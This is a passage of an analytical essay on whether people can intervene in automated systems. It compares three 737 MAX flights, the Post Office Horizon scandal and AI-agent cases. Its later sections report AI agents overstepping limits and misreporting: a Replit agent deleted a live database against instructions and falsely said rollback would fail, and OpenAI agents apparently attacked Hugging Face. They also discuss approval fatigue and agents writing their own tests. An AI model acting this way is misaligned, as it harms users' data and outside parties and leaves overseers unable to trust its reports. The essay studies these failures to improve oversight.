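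In SPAR-H, poor training raises the estimated chance of failure but does not make failure certain. This approach is more lenient than McDermid's claim that people can override a system "only" where they have the skills. SPAR-H's approach may also be more realistic for simple actions such as braking, which a badly trained operator will sometimes get right. The two approaches often lead an employer to the same decision, because an operator who succeeds only some of the time is not a reliable safeguard.

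The accuracy of the estimates depends on how accurately the analyst describes the job. An engineer who assumed that Uber's operators watched the road as instructed would have calculated a low error rate, but recordings of the operator would have shown that the assumption was wrong.

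## Three further cases: the 737 MAX, the Post Office's Horizon system and AI agents

Braking would have prevented the crash in Tempe, and any driver knows how to brake. In other cases people first have to work out what to do, which makes it harder to tell whether they lacked time, knowledge or skill. Comparing three flights of the Boeing 737 MAX helps, because the crews faced nearly the same fault but only one of them recovered.

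### Three flights with the same fault

An airliner's stabiliser is the small horizontal wing at its tail. Pilots tilt it, or "trim" the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The 737 MAX also had an automatic trim function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily, and it could do so again five seconds after the pilots corrected the trim.

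To stop this safely, pilots first bring the aircraft back into balance with the electric trim switches on the control column. They then disconnect the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches and trim by hand, turning a wheel beside their seats.

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
| In the cockpit | Two pilots and an off-duty colleague | Two pilots, who sent for an engineer | Two pilots |
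| What the pilots had learnt about MCAS | Nothing | Nothing | Boeing had informed their airline |
| Time before they turned to the cutout switches | 3 minutes 40 seconds | They never did | About 35 seconds |
| Trimming by hand | Worked | Not tried | The crew found that it did not work |
| Outcome | Landed safely | All 189 people on board died | All 157 people on board died |

The Lion Air details come from KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the crash. The 35-second figure comes from the preliminary report that Ethiopian investigators published in April 2019.

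Flight 043 left Bali for Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. At takeoff, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning that the wings are about to lose lift, and it kept shaking throughout the 96-minute flight. The captain suspected his own display, handed the flying to the first officer and confirmed the fault against a standby instrument. The off-duty pilot in the spare seat then warned that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back.

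The captain decided that the stabiliser was "running away", a fault with its own emergency procedure, and moved the cutout switches. By then MCAS had activated 12 times. He moved the switches back a few minutes later, but the nose-down trim returned almost at once. He used the cutout switches again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

The same aircraft took off as flight 610 early the next morning. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain used the electric trim switches to counter 21 activations in a little over five minutes, and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. He then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed in bursts too short to undo each MCAS activation, and pulled on the control column with up to 103 pounds of force. The recordings end 66 seconds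 after the captain's request.

### What flight 043 had that flight 610 lacked

Neither Lion Air crew knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual and training. That ignorance alone therefore cannot explain why one crew recovered and the other did not. Flight 043's captain knew that something was moving the trim and that two switches would stop it, which was enough for him to intervene. If an analyst had decided in advance that the knowledge condition required pilots to understand MCAS, this flight would count against the condition.

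Flight 043's crew had several other advantages. An engineer had told the captain about the replaced sensor, and the captain had mentioned it in his briefing, which may be why he suspected his own display so early. Somebody else was flying, so he was free to think about the trim, and a third pilot was watching the aircraft's path. The captain made an urgency call to air traffic control, which let the crew keep flying straight ahead.

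Flight 610's pilots did not discuss the earlier faults before take-off, and they never declared an emergency. After they reported a flight control problem, the controller gave them eight changes of heading. The captain flew while the first officer searched for a checklist, so both had little attention left for the pattern in the trim. The captain sent for an engineer, and about three minutes before the crash the cockpit recorder picked up a sound like the door opening. If the engineer came in, an extra person at that late stage was not enough to prevent the crash.

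The knowledge that would have helped flight 610's pilots existed the previous evening, but most of it did not reach them. Flight 043's captain recorded three instrument faults in the maintenance log but did not mention the shaking column, the runaway stabiliser or the use of the cutout switches. His separate safety report did mention automatic trim "running to the wrong direction". He filed it outside office hours, and the safety department acknowledged it at about 8.30 the next morning, two hours after the crash.

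### Whether flight 610 had enough time and information

On flight 610, 5 minutes and 21 seconds passed between the first MCAS activation and the captain's request to hand over control. Flight 043's crew had found the solution in 3 minutes and 40 seconds, so by that comparison flight 610 met the time condition.

But the captain was partly creating that time himself. KNKT gives the stabiliser's speed as 0.81 degrees in 3 seconds and its full nose-down movement as 4.2 degrees. MCAS could cover that distance in

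4.2 / (0.81 / 3) ≈ 16 seconds

of movement, spread over two activations that nobody corrected. Each time the captain trimmed back, he postponed that moment. When the first officer trimmed too little, the crew had about a minute left. The available time in this case depended on a skill, and a simple comparison of the two intervals would miss that.

The first officer also sought an independent check by asking the air traffic controller what altitude and speed the radar showed. But the controller's altitude figure came from the aircraft's own transmitter, so it could repeat an error on board. The radar measured speed over the ground separately, but the pilots needed to check their speed through the air, which differs from ground speed because of wind.

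The aircraft had an independent sensor on its right side that was giving normal readings. The flight recorder stored the values from both sensors, which were 21 degrees apart. Boeing had intended the cockpit display to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the software supplied to Boeing showed the warning only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Lion Air had not chosen the indicator, so the pilots had no way to learn what the right sensor was reading.

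Their checklist did not help much either. They were supposed to compare speed displays once the aircraft was steady, but repeated trim movements kept it unsteady. The displays differed by about 15 knots, and the checklist's criterion for an unreliable speed was a difference of more than 20 knots from the expected value. Flight 610 therefore fails the knowledge condition. The captain had the skill to hold the aircraft with electric trim, but the first officer apparently did not, at least without being told what to expect.

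The strongest rival explanation is that the pilots worked badly together. Examiners had noted weaknesses in the first officer's handling of the aircraft and in the captain's teamwork, and KNKT thinks both mattered. These weaknesses probably reduced the chance of recovery. But airlines employ pilots of varying ability, so a manufacturer cannot rely on a safeguard that only an unusually good crew can operate.

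### The pilots in Boeing's safety analysis

Boeing classed a false MCAS activation as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would begin to respond within 3 seconds and would respond correctly. With that classification, Boeing did not have to do the more detailed failure analysis that might have exposed the danger of using one sensor.

Pilots on both Lion Air flights first reacted within 2 or 3 seconds, by pulling on the column, but flight 043's crew took 220 seconds to understand what was happening. Drivers who take over from automated cars can also react quickly without understanding the problem.

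Boeing's simulator tests also left out much of what made the problem hard to recognise. They moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the false sensor reading, so test pilots did not face a shaking control column and several warnings at once. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to correct the trim fully each time.

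A rough calculation shows how reliable the pilots would have had to be. KNKT estimates that the sensors failed about once per million flight hours. American guidance says that failures which prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion hours. If pilots are the only safeguard, the share of false activations they may mishandle is at most

(1 / 1,000,000,000) / (1 / 1,000,000) = 1 in 1,000

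To show with 95% confidence that pilots would mishandle no more than one activation in 1,000, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. The estimated sensor failure rate is based on a single accident and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even if sensors failed only once in ten million hours, the highest acceptable rate of pilot error would be one activation in 100.

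KNKT notes that the American rules leave human error out of the probability calculation, although designers often rely on the crew to contain a failure. Alexander and colleagues at York objected to this kind of reasoning in 2009, nine years before the Lion Air crash.

### Ethiopian 302 and the trim wheel

Pilots had been given more information by the time of flight 302. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin that directed pilots to the runaway stabiliser procedure. The NTSB says that Boeing had provided information about MCAS to all 737 MAX operators four months before the Ethiopian crash. Informing an airline does not ensure that its pilots are taught, but the first officer on flight 302 called for the cutout switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. Flight 043's crew had taken more than six times as long.

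This comparison suggests that the information helped the pilots recognise the problem. But it covers only two crews, and the MCAS movements on flight 302 were larger at the start and may have been easier to notice.

After moving the switches, the pilots tried to trim by hand, but it did not work. The wheel itself may have been working properly. The air load on a stabiliser rises with speed, and rises further when pilots pull hard on the column, so the wheel can become extremely difficult to turn. Flight 043's crew could trim by hand because they had brought the aircraft much closer to balance. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022) includes tests of the trim wheel in a simulator and on a test rig.

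In November 2018 the American regulator had told pilots that they could relieve the load with electric trim before using the cutout switches, but it did not require them to. A pilot could therefore follow the procedure promptly and still be unable to turn the trim wheel. KNKT adds that training for pilots moving to the 737 MAX did not repeat the runaway stabiliser procedure. There is no evidence that flight 302's pilots had practised turning the wheel against a heavy load, so the verdict on skill has to be "unknown".

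The crew may also not have had enough time. About 3 minutes and 45 seconds passed between the first MCAS activation and the end of the recording. That was plenty of time to move the switches, but perhaps not to rebalance the aircraft with a wheel that barely turned.

Accident investigators disagree about how much the pilots contributed to the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that the Ethiopian investigation named repeated MCAS inputs, caused by a false sensor reading, as the probable cause. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, from France's accident investigation bureau (BEA), lists inappropriate crew actions among the events leading to the crash. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, some people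 involved in the investigation think the pilots' performance mattered more than the design.

These explanations are compatible. The preliminary report shows that the engines stayed close to take-off power, so the aircraft kept gaining speed. If the pilots had slowed it down, they might have been able to turn the trim wheel. But the design had left them dealing with a shaking control column, conflicting displays and an aircraft that kept pitching nose-down. The most useful lesson for designers is that a control that works in normal conditions can fail in the emergency it is meant for.

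### Horizon and the missing records

The pilots had minutes at most, which makes it hard to separate a lack of knowledge from a lack of time. Sub-postmasters, who managed British post office branches, often had weeks to examine a problem with their accounts.

The Post Office introduced Horizon, its branch accounting software, in 1999 and 2000. Horizon was automated rather than autonomous, since it recorded transactions and added them up by fixed rules. It is still a fair test of McDermid's argument because sub-postmasters had to accept or dispute its figures. Errors in the software sometimes made money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded repayment and prosecuted sub-postmasters until 2015. In December 2019 the High Court in London ruled that Horizon's errors could cause such shortfalls, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment.

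The BBC reports that more than 900 sub-postmasters were wrongly accused. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), the Post Office held some people liable for small sums, while others went to prison for crimes they had not committed.

The intervention that could have prevented this was to show that a shortfall was false before anyone had to repay it. A shortfall is a simple subtraction:

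shortfall = cash that Horizon expects − cash in the branch

Suppose Horizon shows that a branch should hold £42,000 in cash, but the sub-postmaster counts £37,000. She can confirm the £37,000 by counting the notes again and asking her assistant to count them, but this won't show whether the £42,000 is right, because that figure comes from Horizon. Theft by the assistant and a software error would both produce a £5,000 shortfall.

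Sub-postmasters had some separate records, such as receipts and customers' slips. Expert witnesses at the 2019 trial agreed that sub-postmasters could trace the causes of some shortfalls from the reports and data available in their branches. Other causes would be difficult or impossible for them to find without the Post Office's help, because these causes lay in parts of the system that sub-postmasters could not see. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the detailed logs.

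The time condition was met, since branches balanced their accounts every few weeks and some disputes lasted for years. It is fair to say the skill condition was also met, since most sub-postmasters could keep books and many had done so on paper before Horizon. The knowledge condition was not met, and another month with the same figures would have changed little.

### Knowledge or power

The Horizon case does not fully isolate the effect of knowledge, because sub-postmasters also had very little power. The Post Office wrote their contracts, could dismiss them and brought prosecutions against them. Even a sub-postmaster who could prove that Horizon was wrong needed somebody in authority to listen. In a statement by the Post Office (2025), its chair, Nigel Railton, acknowledged that it "did not listen to postmasters".

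The experience of Alan Bates, who later led the sub-postmasters' legal campaign, supports this explanation. He traced most of an early shortfall at his branch in Wales to duplicated entries and refused to accept responsibility for losses he could not investigate. Although he knew more than many of his colleagues, he could not control the outcome, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003.

Giving sub-postmasters power without knowledge would not have been enough either. If the Post Office had let them cancel any shortfall by pressing a button, honest sub-postmasters would have escaped false debts, but they would also have cancelled real losses, including thefts by staff, because they couldn't tell which shortfalls were real. They needed both access to the records and the authority to make a correction.

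*Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1* (Jones, 2025), a message to a system safety mailing list, quotes the inquiry's finding about people inside the Post Office. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that a number of employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make mistakes. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate.

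The Post Office had years to act, could obtain Fujitsu's logs and had the authority to stop prosecutions. For its senior staff, willingness is the condition that most clearly failed. Some of them may have lacked knowledge, since "should have known" covers people who never asked, but they could have got it far more easily than a sub-postmaster could. An investigator who asked only whether "a human" was able to intervene would miss that different people held the knowledge, the power and the reason to use them.

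### Requests for approval from AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction, for example by writing and running code. Many agents ask the user for permission before some actions. This appears to give the user enough time to intervene, because the agent does not take the action until the user answers.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that human oversight of AI agents often fails in practice. Users get so many approval requests that they stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Agents also produce plans, code and records of their actions faster than people can read them. Users want their task finished as well as checked, and careful review delays the work.

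In research by Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced software developers who supervise coding agents used shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and can be reasonable for minor changes. But the plan comes from the agent being judged. If the agent also wrote the tests, one misunderstanding can produce both faulty code and a test that accepts it, which is a common-cause failure.

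Neither the evidence about these habits nor the approval rate measures how many harmful requests people approve. Two developers could each receive 1,000 requests, 5 of them harmful, and each refuse 20. One who refuses at random would stop an average of 0.1 harmful requests, while one who reads carefully might stop 4. Both would have an approval rate of 98%, and only a test with harmful requests planted among ordinary ones would distinguish them.

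Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers build agents that pause at important moments and include screens that help users regain their understanding of the task. They want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their expertise. These measures would mainly help with attention and skill. They would help less with independent knowledge unless the screens also showed evidence from outside the agent, such as the database's own record of changes. Mitchell and colleagues similarly write that a human in the loop is meaningful only if the person can "independently see into the loop".

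### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his public account, he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. The agent then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. When he asked about recovering the data, the agent replied that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. Within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from those used for development.

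To prevent the deletion, Lemkin would have needed a warning before it happened. He had none, so the time condition was not met, however well he understood databases. His instruction to change nothing was not a working control either, because the agent could fail to follow it. A database configured to reject deletion commands would have blocked the action.

He did have time to restore the data. The agent's reply was false, and he could test it against the database. The test gave him independent knowledge in McDermid's sense, and it carried little risk because a failed rollback would probably have left him no worse off. A user who accepted the reply would have had the same time and the same rollback function, but might have abandoned recoverable data.

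The strongest rival explanation for the deletion is that the agent should not have had access to the live database. This is more convincing than any explanation based on Lemkin's abilities. Replit's main remedy supports it, since separating the databases removes the hazard without relying on anyone to notice a bad command. It does not explain the recovery, which depended on what Lemkin chose to check.

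### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A year later, a much larger incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and coverage by Fortune and Axios.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | An attack on Hugging Face takes place |
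| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood, publish reports |

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents four days later, a week after the attack ended. Whatever OpenAI's staff could see on 11 July, they did not make this connection in time to prevent the attack. Once they had made it, they were able to act, which suggests that they had authority and a working control by 20 July.

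The dates do not show which condition failed during the attack. If OpenAI's staff had no cue that a person could notice, the verdict on time would be "not met". If they had a cue but did not look, the verdict on attention would be "not met", and if they looked but misunderstood it, the same would apply to knowledge. The verdict on time is therefore "unknown". So is the verdict on skill, because nobody can judge how well people would have carried out an intervention they did not attempt.

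The timeline shows why outside sources matter, because Hugging Face's records did not depend on OpenAI's agents or monitoring. A company that runs agents can arrange to receive this kind of information quickly, for example by giving other organisations a contact who can stop the agents at any hour. This would only limit the damage, since the victim usually notices an attack after it has begun.

As with the deleted database, weak containment is a strong rival explanation. If the agents had been unable to reach Hugging Face, nobody would have had to notice what they were doing. OpenAI's response is consistent with this, because the company contained the agents and paused training rather than just asking people to watch more closely.

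### The cases side by side

| Case | Time | Independent knowledge | Practised skill | Other conditions | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043 | Met | Met for using the cutout switches | Met | Met | The crew was fortunate to have a third pilot |
| Lion Air 610 | Met while the captain kept trimming | Not met | Met for the captain's trimming, not for the first officer's | Attention not met | Poor teamwork and weak handling |
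| Ethiopian 302 | Unknown | Partly met | Unknown | Working control in doubt | The pilots let the aircraft gain too much speed |
| Horizon, sub-postmasters | Met | Not met | Met | Authority not met | They had too little power for knowledge to matter |
| Replit, preventing the deletion | Not met | Not met | Unknown | Working control not met | The agent had access to live data |
| Replit, restoring the data | Met | Met | Met | Met | The platform had kept a usable earlier version |
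| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unknown | Not met before 20 July | Unknown | Authority and control met by 20 July | Containment was too weak |

The 737 MAX flights make it easiest to distinguish the effects of each condition, because the fault was almost the same each time while the pilots' circumstances varied. The crew of flight 043 recovered without knowing about MCAS. The pilots of flight 302 quickly identified the right switches but still lost the aircraft, which points to the trim wheel and the aircraft's speed as possible factors. An investigator who had only flight 610 to study could attribute the whole accident to the missing manual pages.

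Horizon is better for separating knowledge from time, since the sub-postmasters had plenty of time. It cannot separate knowledge from power, because almost everyone who lacked the records also lacked the authority to challenge the Post Office. The Hugging Face incident is the least useful for separating the conditions. Its dates show when people understood what had happened, but not what anyone could have noticed or done during the attack.

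Even comparing the three flights does not separate the effect of knowledge from that of teamwork, because flight 043 had both a briefing about the sensor and a third pilot. To separate them in a simulator, researchers could put 80 ordinary crews through the same false sensor reading, tell half of them about the replaced sensor, and give half of each group an extra pilot. With 20 crews in each of the four groups, a large effect of either should be visible. The experiment would also show how often crews recover with neither, which Boeing needed to know before it relied on pilots to do so.
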